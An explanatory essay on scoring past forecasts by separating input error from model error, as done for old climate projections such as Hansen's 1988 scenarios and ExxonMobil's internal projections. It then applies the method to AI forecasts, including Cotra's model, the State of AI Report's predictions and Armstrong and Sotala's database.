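# Scoring Past AI Forecasts with the Methods Used on Old Climate Projections

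## How climate scientists scored their old projections

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what later happened. Climate science offers good examples because modellers have published dated, numerical projections of the Earth's average surface temperature since 1970, and several groups have measured that temperature throughout. Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) have a shorter and messier record, but some are now old enough to score. Scoring them raises a difficulty that climate scientists faced first.

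To project global warming, scientists have to assume how much carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases people will emit, then calculate how much the planet will warm in response. A projection can miss because either the assumption or the calculation was wrong. It can also match the observed temperature when both were wrong, if the errors cancel. Someone deciding whether to trust the same model's next projection needs to know where the error lay, and can't tell from the temperature alone.

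*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested the inputs and the model separately for 17 old projections. The same approach can be used on AI forecasts, with computing power in place of greenhouse gases.

### Terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen or how likely an outcome is. A *projection* is a forecast of what will happen if the inputs follow a given path. An *input* is a quantity that drives the outcome, and the *response* is how much the outcome changes for a given change in the inputs. In climate work, the main input is *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers, measured in watts per square metre.

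*Input error* is the part of a forecast's error that comes from assuming the wrong inputs. *Model error* is the part that comes from assuming the wrong response to them. *Measurement error* comes from faults in the record of what happened, or from measuring a different quantity from the one the forecaster predicted.

Climate scientists often use "forecast" and "projection" more narrowly. *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2022) reserves "forecast" for a model run that starts from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere, and "projection" for a run that starts from any state and follows a given path of forcing. A scorer can judge such a projection on its trend over decades, but not on its year-to-year variations.

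A *hindcast* is a model run over a past period, which the modeller compares with the known record. A *baseline* is a simple rival forecast, such as no change or a continued trend, that a useful forecast must beat. A *skill score* measures how much a forecast improves on the baseline. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The WMO, the United Nations weather agency, also defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast.

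In AI forecasting, *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

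### How the 2020 study worked

Hausfather and colleagues first searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave future global temperatures for at least two points in time and a series of future forcings that included at least carbon dioxide. Eleven papers met both conditions and gave 14 projections, since some modellers had run several scenarios. From the mid-1990s, most such work fed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, so the team added the main projections from its first three reports (1990, 1995 and 2001), for a total of 17. They also scored the fourth report, from 2007, but left it out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to support firm conclusions.

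Hausfather and colleagues could not include a paper that projected temperature without giving a path for carbon dioxide, however accurate it was, because nobody could work out afterwards what the projection had depended on. They also wanted cases where the modellers had meant their forcing to be realistic and the real forcing came out broadly similar. That rule excludes a model of the climate after a nuclear war, because the war it assumes has not happened.

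Old projections are easier to score if their inputs and outputs were recorded, because the original model may no longer work as it did. The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves tried to re-run the NASA model behind a famous 1988 projection. The code still existed, but later changes to it had altered the results substantially, as Annan recounted on their blog, julesandjames (2010), so they had to rely on a single printed plot. Hausfather and colleagues likewise read some of their numbers off published figures.

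The scientists compared each projection with events from its year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. For temperature, they used five records from different groups. For forcing, they used 1,000 estimates, each a plausible history given the observations. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, attributes most of the uncertainty in forcing to aerosols, fine particles in the air (*How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, 2019). Combining the five temperature records with the 1,000 forcing histories gives 5,000 versions of what happened, and the scores on forcing include a range that reflects them.

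The scientists could not remove one mismatch between the old models and the temperature records. The models give air temperature everywhere, while the records use sea surface temperature for the oceans, and the water warms a little more slowly than the air. Between 1970 and 2017, this makes a modelled trend look about 7% too high, give or take 5 percentage points. The old models did not include sea surface temperatures, so nobody can redo the comparison with matching data. A small part of any apparent excess warming in the models therefore comes from this mismatch.

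Then came two comparisons. The plain one sets projected warming per decade beside observed warming per decade. The other sets warming against forcing, in a measure they call implied TCR:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

TCR is the transient climate response, the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have fully warmed in response. ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the scientists fixed at 3.7 watts per square metre. To calculate TCR, they fitted a line through temperature plotted against forcing and multiplied its slope by 3.7.

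An example with invented numbers shows why warming is divided by forcing. Suppose that forcing actually rises by 0.4 watts per square metre in a decade and temperature by 0.2°C. The implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 1.85°C. Now suppose that a modeller had assumed a rise in forcing of 0.6 and projected 0.3°C of warming. The projection overstates the warming by half, but its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.3 / 0.6, also 1.85°C. The modeller correctly estimated how much the planet warms for a given rise in forcing, and the error came from the assumed emissions.

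The division works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing, which is true when forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature. A volcanic eruption reduces forcing suddenly, and temperature does not follow in step, so Hausfather and colleagues left volcanoes and the sun out of ΔF. Warming is also less proportional to forcing when forcing grows quickly. The oceans fall further behind, less of the eventual warming has appeared by any given date, and the implied TCR comes out low. In most of the 17 projections, forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the observed rate, which Hausfather and colleagues judged slow enough.

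For each comparison, they calculated the difference between the projected and observed figures, along with its 95% confidence interval. They called the projection *consistent* with observations if the interval included zero. This test is lenient when the evidence is poor, because a wide interval is more likely to include zero.

Skill is the more demanding measure. They followed Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, and compared the root-mean-square error of each projection with the error of a forecast of no change. In effect:

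skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of "no change")

When a projection is scored on a single trend, the no-change forecast misses all of the observed warming, so skill is 1 minus the projection's proportional error. A projection 20% too high or too low scores 0.8. One with twice the observed warming scores 0, as does one with no warming. Other scores square the errors first, as Risbey and colleagues do in their examples, so a trend 50% too high scores 0.75 instead of 0.5. Comparing skill across studies therefore requires checking the formula as well as the baseline.

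In 1988, assuming no change in temperature was the better of the obvious baselines for judging a climate model. According to julesandjames, Annan and Hargreaves tested simple rules for making 20-year forecasts on the temperature record and found that extending a trend did worse than assuming no change. Earlier trends, from 1880 to 1910 and from 1910 to 1940, had stopped abruptly. Annan added that, with warming now well established, most people would choose a continued trend as the natural forecast. The scores from 1970 to 2017 therefore compare projections with a no-change rule that was reasonable at the start of the period but easy to beat by the end.

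Scoring obsolete models avoids a problem with hindcasts, in which scientists run a modern model over a past period, such as the twentieth century, and check the fit. Climate models contain parameters that stand in for processes too small or too poorly understood to calculate, and modellers set some of these with past temperatures in view. A good hindcast may therefore show only that they tuned the model well. Old projections don't have this problem, because nobody in 1975 could tune a model to the temperatures of 1995. Modellers in the early 1970s also had no warming trend to extend, since scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades.

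The 17 projections are still limited evidence. Risbey and colleagues point out that skill is strictly a property of a system that makes many forecasts, so calling any single forecast skilful is imprecise. All 17 were also tested against the same planet and the same stretch of history. If some unmodelled influence had warmed the Earth a little between 1980 and 2017, it would have raised or lowered most of their scores together.

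### Results

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time. Four others projected too much warming: one by the economist William Nordhaus (1977), one by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson (1981), and two scenarios that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988. Three projected too little: one by Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider (1971), one of the two that Hansen's group made in 1981, and the group's remaining 1988 scenario.

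On implied transient climate response (TCR), 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven that had failed earlier now passed, and one that had passed, by the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, now failed.

Average skill was 0.69 on both measures, so taking the assumed forcing into account did not improve it. (The published averages appear to include the IPCC's fourth report; over the 17 projections alone they are 0.70 and 0.69.) When Hausfather and colleagues made this correction, skill rose for eight projections, fell for eight, and stayed the same for one. The correction raises the score of a good model that had bad inputs, and lowers the score of a projection in which errors in the model and the inputs had cancelled out.

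| Projection | Years scored | Skill on warming over time | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
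| IPCC first report | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection has the second-highest score on warming over time but one of the lowest on implied TCR. Several other models of the 1970s, including Syukuro Manabe's, show a milder form of the same pattern. The modelers assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the decades during which the oceans absorb heat, and this made the response too strong. They also counted carbon dioxide as the only driver, leaving out methane, CFCs (the chlorine compounds once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and others, which made the forcing too weak. These two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected warming was about right. Most of the modelers also overestimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up, by as much as 40 parts per million in some of the older projections, which raised the forcing. Someone who judged the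 models in 2000 by temperature alone would have ranked Mitchell's among the best, and would then have expected too much warming from any realistic set of inputs.

These early scores have very wide ranges. Manabe's skill on implied TCR could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. His model counts as consistent with observations partly because the forcing between 1970 and 2000 is so uncertain.

Rasool and Schneider's projection is a clear case of model error, with low skill on both measures and too weak a response. Gavin Schmidt attributes the weak response mainly to two pieces of physics missing from the calculation, one concerning the stratosphere and the other the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and the projection he made with Thompson in 1981 did far better. John Sawyer's 1972 projection scores 0.83 on both measures and got both forcing and warming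 about right, though Schmidt calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

As a group, the 17 projections did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. This is good evidence that early models captured the main mechanism, but weaker evidence about small differences between models, whose ranges overlap heavily.

### Hansen's 1988 projection, worked through

Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that the greenhouse effect had arrived, and the projections his group published that year are the most argued over in the set. The group ran one model under three scenarios. Scenario A assumed deliberately high emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Scenario B, which the group called "perhaps the most plausible of the three", lay between them.

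Scenario B overstated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the central estimate of what really happened. Warming is roughly forcing times response, so the errors multiply, and dividing one by the other leaves the error in the response:

1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model's response was thus about 21% too strong. The published skill scores are consistent with these errors. A 54% error in warming over time should give a skill of about 0.46, and the published median is 0.48. A 21% error in implied TCR should give a skill of 0.79, which matches the published median.

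Hausfather and colleagues write that the excess warming in Scenarios A and B and in the IPCC's first report was "largely driven" by forcing. That is fair for Scenario A and the IPCC report but a little generous for Scenario B. On a logarithmic scale, where the two parts add up to the whole, wrong inputs account for about 55% of Scenario B's miss and the response for the other 45%. Scenario B passes the consistency test on implied TCR because a response 21% too strong is within the uncertainty, but passing does not mean there was no model error.

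Hansen's group drew up the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that cut the production of CFCs. According to *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the growth of carbon dioxide in Scenario B was close to the truth, and the overestimate of CFCs nearly equals the whole excess of forcing. The scenario also had too much methane and nitrous oxide, but that roughly offset some other human influences that the group had left out, which shows that errors can cancel within the inputs as well as between the inputs and the model.

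How much of the miss comes from the inputs depends on which estimate of forcing is used. In an earlier look at the same scenarios, RealClimate (2007) put the excess forcing in Scenario B at only 5 to 10%. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, used another forcing record and got about 16% since 1988. The 2018 RealClimate post gave 20 to 30%. These figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, if each is used to adjust the same 54% miss, the remaining error in the model's response ranges from about 18% to about 47%, even though the model and the temperature record are unchanged.

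The total excess also varies. RealClimate started its trends in 1984, when the group ran the simulations, and got 0.28°C per decade for Scenario B against an observed 0.19 or 0.21, depending on the temperature record, an excess of 33 to 47%. To correct for forcing that was 20 to 30% too high, RealClimate then subtracted 20 to 30% from the projected trend, got 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, and called the match "remarkably close". This overcorrects slightly in the model's favor. The projected trend should instead be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C per decade.

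Scientists can use the remaining mismatch, whatever its exact size, to correct the model. Hansen's model had an equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) of 4.2°C. RealClimate (2009) used the mismatch in Scenario B to infer a real-world value of about 3.4°C, plus or minus about 1°C. The 2018 post suggests that a model with a sensitivity of about 3.6°C would have matched better.

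Critics have objected that this excuses modellers' errors. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar who has long argued with climate modellers about verification, made this objection in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's post. He wrote that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use or treaties, but that a scorer can look back, choose the scenario closest to reality and compare it with the record. By that test, he wrote, the forecast "ran hot". He also thought it absurd to call Hansen's projection and those of four successive IPCC reports all correct, because they disagreed with one another.

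Pielke's first point is hard to dispute. Scenario B did project too much warming, and the 54% figure comes from the study he was commenting on. His second point is weaker, because projections with different inputs can disagree about temperature but agree about how temperature responds to those inputs. Another reader answered him with the example of a doctor who estimates cancer risk for people who smoke one pack a day and for people who smoke two. If the patient smokes a pack and a half, the doctor has not made a mistake, and the estimate can still be checked against how risk rises with smoking. Pielke's complaint still partly applies to the consistency test, because the intervals are so wide that several quite different models can all pass.

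### Where the division fails

Unlike Scenario B, Scenario C has higher skill on warming over time (0.66) than on implied TCR (0.28), where its projected response is much too strong. But both scenarios came from the same model, and a good measure of response should give about the same result for one model whatever the scenario.

Forcing in Scenario C stays roughly flat after 2000, but the surface keeps warming for years because the oceans are still adjusting to the earlier forcing. ΔT keeps growing while ΔF hardly changes, so the ratio of ΔT to ΔF rises even though nothing in the model has changed. Hausfather and colleagues present the case as a limit of their measure, and Schmidt writes that the correction does not work well for scenarios whose forcing is far from linear.

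The same fault appears more faintly in Scenario A. Its warming was about 62% too high, judging by its skill score, and its forcing grew 97% too fast. Dividing 1.62 by 1.97 gives 0.82, a response about 18% too weak. The same model therefore appears to respond too weakly under Scenario A, too strongly under Scenario B, and about 70% too strongly under Scenario C (from a skill of 0.28). Slow ocean warming would produce this order, since implied TCR comes out low when forcing grows quickly and high when it levels off. The 21% for Scenario B is therefore partly a product of the path of the inputs, and its second digit is not reliable.

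*The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), a critical post on the blog of the climatologist Judith Curry, uses Scenario C as an argument against Hansen. The scenario fixed carbon dioxide at 368 parts per million from 2000, while the real level rose to 407 in 2017. Yet by the post's figures, Scenario C had the trend closest to the real one, which the post presents as a puzzle that needs explaining.

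Scenario C's fairly accurate temperature trend can largely be explained by separating the error in its forcing from the error in the model's response. RealClimate estimates that the scenario's forcing was about 40% below the real forcing from 1984 to 2012. Combined with a response about 21% too strong, that should give some 73% of the observed warming. The scenario's trend was 0.16°C per decade, or 76 to 84% of the observed trend, and delayed warming from the oceans would account for a little extra. This arithmetic is rough and uses slightly different periods, but the explanation needs no new physics. Mitchell's 1970 projection similarly got a fairly good temperature from weak inputs and a strong response.

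### ExxonMobil's projections

Three years later, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes used the same method in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) to find out how much the oil company's own scientists had understood about warming while the company publicly cast doubt on it. They went through 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and kept those that gave both a future temperature series and a future path for at least carbon dioxide. Twelve documents from 1977 to 2003 qualified, and they contained 16 projections. ExxonMobil scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside work.

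Ten of the 16 Exxon projections were consistent with observations when scored on warming over time, and 12 were consistent when scored on implied transient climate response (TCR). Their average skill was 67% on both measures, close to the 69% that Hausfather and colleagues had found for academic and government models. The 12 projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72% on warming over time and 75% on implied TCR. The earliest graph, which an Exxon scientist showed to management in 1977, scored below zero on both measures, which means it did worse than a forecast of no change.

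Two of the ExxonMobil study's authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so it matters that they used a procedure that others had already published. They still had to make choices, including how to count the projections, which explains part of the range in their summary that 63 to 83% were accurate. Ten of 16 projections passed one test, or 63%. If all the scenarios in one graph count as a single projection, 10 of 12 pass the same test, or 83%. The study's collection also overlaps with that of the 2020 study, which includes two of the projections that ExxonMobil scientists reported, but leaving those two out made almost no difference.

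Where a document gave only carbon dioxide, Supran and colleagues calculated the forcing from its concentration, as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the starting level (a doubling gives 3.7). They justify leaving out everything else by arguing that warming from other gases and cooling from other sources have roughly cancelled over the past 150 years. That assumption is less secure over the shorter periods considered here. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the weak forcing in several 1970s projections to this omission.

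An internal Exxon projection from 1982 had a skill score of 82% on warming over time but narrowly failed the consistency test. Its graph had no uncertainty bars, and Supran and colleagues note that a projection without them has less room to pass. A wide stated range makes the test easier to pass, which is a good reason to report skill scores alongside any count of passes. Like Mitchell's projection, Exxon's did worse on implied TCR than on temperature, scoring only 37%.

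The best check on the method is a model that Martin Hoffert and the Exxon scientist Brian Flannery published in 1985. They ran it with high, middle and low paths for carbon dioxide. On warming over time, the three projections scored 28%, 99% and 64%, so a reader who saw only one would have judged the model very differently depending on which it was. On implied transient climate response (TCR), they scored 92%, 89% and 77%.

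## Which past AI forecasts can be scored

The choice of which forecasts to score can decide the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what its editors call the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had come due, and only one, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was right. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A month later, Todd (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He looked mostly at forecasts that researchers had collected from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), and found that most of them underestimated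 the speed of progress. Both conclusions can be correct because they concern different forecasts. A scorer therefore needs to write down a rule for which forecasts to include before checking any outcomes.

### An inclusion rule

A rule for AI modelled on the climate study's has three conditions:

1. A surviving copy shows the forecaster's wording on a known date.
2. The forecaster named an outcome that other people can check and a date for it, and that date has passed.
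3. The forecaster stated a path for at least one input, such as training compute.

A forecast can be scored for accuracy if it meets the first two conditions. It must also meet the third for anyone to tell how much of its error came from its inputs and how much from its model.

The first condition excludes predictions known only from later retellings. It also excludes web pages that their authors keep updating, unless someone saved the original.

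The second excludes far more forecasts. In the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives humanity "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, which sets a deadline but names no event to check. The journalist Kevin Roose's forecast passes. He predicted that one or more companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A scorer only has to check whether a company made the claim, not whether the claim is right.

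In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest extracting a checkable claim from vaguer statements. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a logical theorem about self-reference makes AI impossible. Armstrong and Sotala propose replacing this with the milder prediction that self-reference will cause problems for programmers. This is useful for clarifying an argument but risky for scoring, because the scorer grades a sentence Lucas never wrote.

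How long to wait before scoring a forecast depends on the outcome it predicts. Hausfather and colleagues found ten years too short to judge a temperature trend. The top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% by September 2026, so two years were enough. Over roughly the first of those years, the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, a difference of two respondents in a single poll of a thousand people.

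The third condition excludes nearly all surveys, but some surprisingly old predictions meet it. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common type of prediction, that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power. A scorer can check separately whether computers reached that processing power on time and whether human-level AI followed.

Climate scientists also left out scenarios whose conditions never came about. For the same reason, the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment can't be scored until somebody builds such an AI.

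A forecast can be scored without a probability, but the scorer should record whether the forecaster gave one. "AI by 2045" could mean an even chance or near certainty, and those deserve different scores if AI has not arrived by then.

### The available records

The AI work closest to an old climate model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make that affordable. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, for the same funder, adds the feedback when AI starts to speed up AI research. The main events in both models have not happened yet, but both include assumptions about inputs for dates that have passed.

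Two dated scenarios also state their inputs. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumes that training compute and algorithmic progress each add about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute. It calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, describes dated events, with figures for compute, revenue and capability. Todd notes that the team meant it as their single most likely course of events, and that it ran faster than their median forecast. They therefore thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario, so scoring it as a median forecast would judge them too harshly.

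Most other records come from organisers who asked people for forecasts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones in 2016 and has repeated the exercise since. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the 2016 forecasts with events. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and its organisers gave the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The same institute runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, has run yearly surveys, and Epoch AI, a research institute, helped analyse the 2025 results.

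These organisers did not ask forecasters what inputs they assumed. Some Metaculus questions were about compute, such as how much a dollar would buy, but nobody had to state what benchmark score would follow from it. Written explanations could fill the gap, and Murphy and colleagues have 1.7 million words of them. The AI Digest survey suggests that few may be specific enough to help. Epoch AI read 33 explanations of forecasts of AI companies' revenue, just to check whether people had understood which kind of revenue the question meant, and found 22 too vague to tell.

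The third kind of record is a list of individual predictions. The table includes three such lists: Armstrong and Sotala's database, the Ledger, and the predictions in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field.

| Record | Date | Who forecast | What they forecast | Inputs stated | Probabilities given | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | One analyst | When transformative AI becomes affordable to train | Yes | Yes | Inputs so far |
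| Davidson's model | 2023 | One analyst | How fast AI goes from partial to full automation | Yes | Yes | Inputs so far |
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Compute, capability, investment and politics into the 2030s | Yes | Mostly no | Some claims; AGI date still open |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Compute, revenue, capability and events through 2027 | Yes | No | Predictions for 2025, including 15 numerical ones |
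| AI Impacts surveys | 2016 onwards | 352 AI researchers in 2016; over 1,000 in 2024 | Dates for milestones and human-level AI | No | Yes | Some milestones |
| Metaculus tournament | 2019 onwards | Website users | Benchmarks, compute, papers, economic indicators | No | Yes | 69 of 111 by June 2023 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | Short-run indicators and long-run catastrophes | No | Yes | 38 of 172, many not about AI |
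| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2025 onwards | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Benchmarks, adoption, research, revenue | No | Yes | A few |
| AI Digest survey | For 2025 | 421 volunteers | Benchmarks, risk levels, revenue, public concern | No | On 4 questions | 10 of 11; one void |
| Armstrong and Sotala's database | 1950s–2012 | Researchers, writers, others | Date of human-level AI | Sometimes | Sometimes | 15 of 95 by 2012 |
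| State of AI Report | 2018 onwards | The report's authors | Events within a year | No | No | 69 of 78 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Various | Public figures | Prominent claims | No | No | 5 of 11 |

A scorer can separate input error from model error only with the first four records, which represent the views of a handful of people. The surveys and tournaments include hundreds of forecasters but no inputs. No AI record yet matches the climate study's 17 projections, which all have inputs and mostly have decades of results.

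### Armstrong and Sotala's dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster put the probability at 50%, or the median answer to a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

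The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about the field. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this because, of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The other is that AI is always about 20 years away. The data fit this claim better, since 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert" put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put AI about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures.

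Neither comparison is valid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and one of its labels was "expert authority". That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument went into the other group. Some forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

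When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54% of those by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The groups are tiny, so these percentages are rough. They still weaken the claim that expertise makes no visible difference, but they don't show which group was more accurate.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. If there is still no AI by 2005, two of the 10-year predictions and one of the 20-year predictions have failed, but none of the 30-year ones have. The failed predictions are therefore shorter-range on average than the whole set, even though people made the same kinds of predictions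 each time. So if the failed predictions and the whole set look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the later predictions probably differ from the earlier ones, which is roughly the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, cutting the 95 entries to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed surveys entered as single predictions, duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI, and added a few missing entries. The cleaning left the median date at 2030, but interpreting the statements differently moved it to 2037. Armstrong's midpoint rule could turn "within about 100 years" into 50 years but leave "in about 100 years" at 100, though the speakers probably meant much the same. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not.

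The predictions still disagree widely after the corrections, and if people's dates for one event are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong. But the database could not have produced a useful hit rate, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Every prediction that had come due was a miss, and the rest, including any that were correct, were still open.

### The State of AI Report's record

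Short deadlines avoid that problem. Since 2018, the State of AI Report has ended each edition with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months, then graded them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. With half credit, the yearly rate has ranged from 44% for the 2018 predictions to 75% for the 2019 predictions, but each year has so few predictions that changing one verdict can move the rate by 10 points or more.

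On predictions made up to 2024, the authors scored 75% for industry, 63% for research, 44% for hardware, and 38% for both geopolitics and investment, though the last two categories had only four predictions each. They attribute many misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

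The authors admit that grading involves judgment, and they publish a reason for every verdict, so a reader can check. Several hits in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists them all, look generous:

- In 2021 the authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record holder with a tenth of its parameters. The model they cite had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.5% against 90.9%.
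- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the US top 10 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. As evidence they give a song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. Their list now has "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 edition broadened the wording, although their stated policy is never to edit a prediction. They cite reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was raising money and that cloud companies were designing chips.

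If all three became misses, the rate of full hits would fall only from 48% to 43%. Few forecasters publish enough for anyone to make this calculation. The partial grades are looser. The authors define a partial hit as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Yet in 2024 they gave one to a prediction about an election-related investigation, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", and in 2026 they gave another to a prediction about data centres swaying the midterm elections, before the elections took place.

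Even with perfect grading, a hit rate would not show how good the forecasters are. The authors reject a coin flip as the standard, since many of their predictions were unlikely to come true. Getting five out of ten predictions right is impressive if each event had a 30% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance, and nobody can tell which case applies without stated probabilities. One correct prediction for 2019 was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The highest total the authors cite is 1.45 million, yet the prediction received the same credit as the far bolder one that DeepMind would master the video game StarCraft.

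A hit rate also doesn't show the direction or size of errors. Some of the 23 incorrect forecasts were too high and others were too low. For example, the authors predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, but it roughly doubled. They also stated no inputs, so an incorrect forecast of a new model's size could reflect wrong assumptions about budgets, technology, or both.

### Selection bias and self-grading

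People remember and repeat bold predictions more than cautious ones. AI Impacts found six public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980, all of which put it less than 30 years away. In the 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers, and their median answer was 50 years. His form apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50, so the median is imprecise, but the researchers were clearly less optimistic than the people who made the six public predictions. In more recent data, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the survey dates were later by roughly a decade, though about half the surveys showed little difference. This pattern probably explains part of the gap between the Ledger's verdict and Todd's.

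Clear predictions are easier to grade than vague ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) notes that this tilts any scorecard towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. It marks three of the eight main predictions in *Situational Awareness* as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fade. The scorecard acknowledges that this verdict depends on reading the claim broadly, as a careful reader in 2024 would have, because the very best models are still proprietary.

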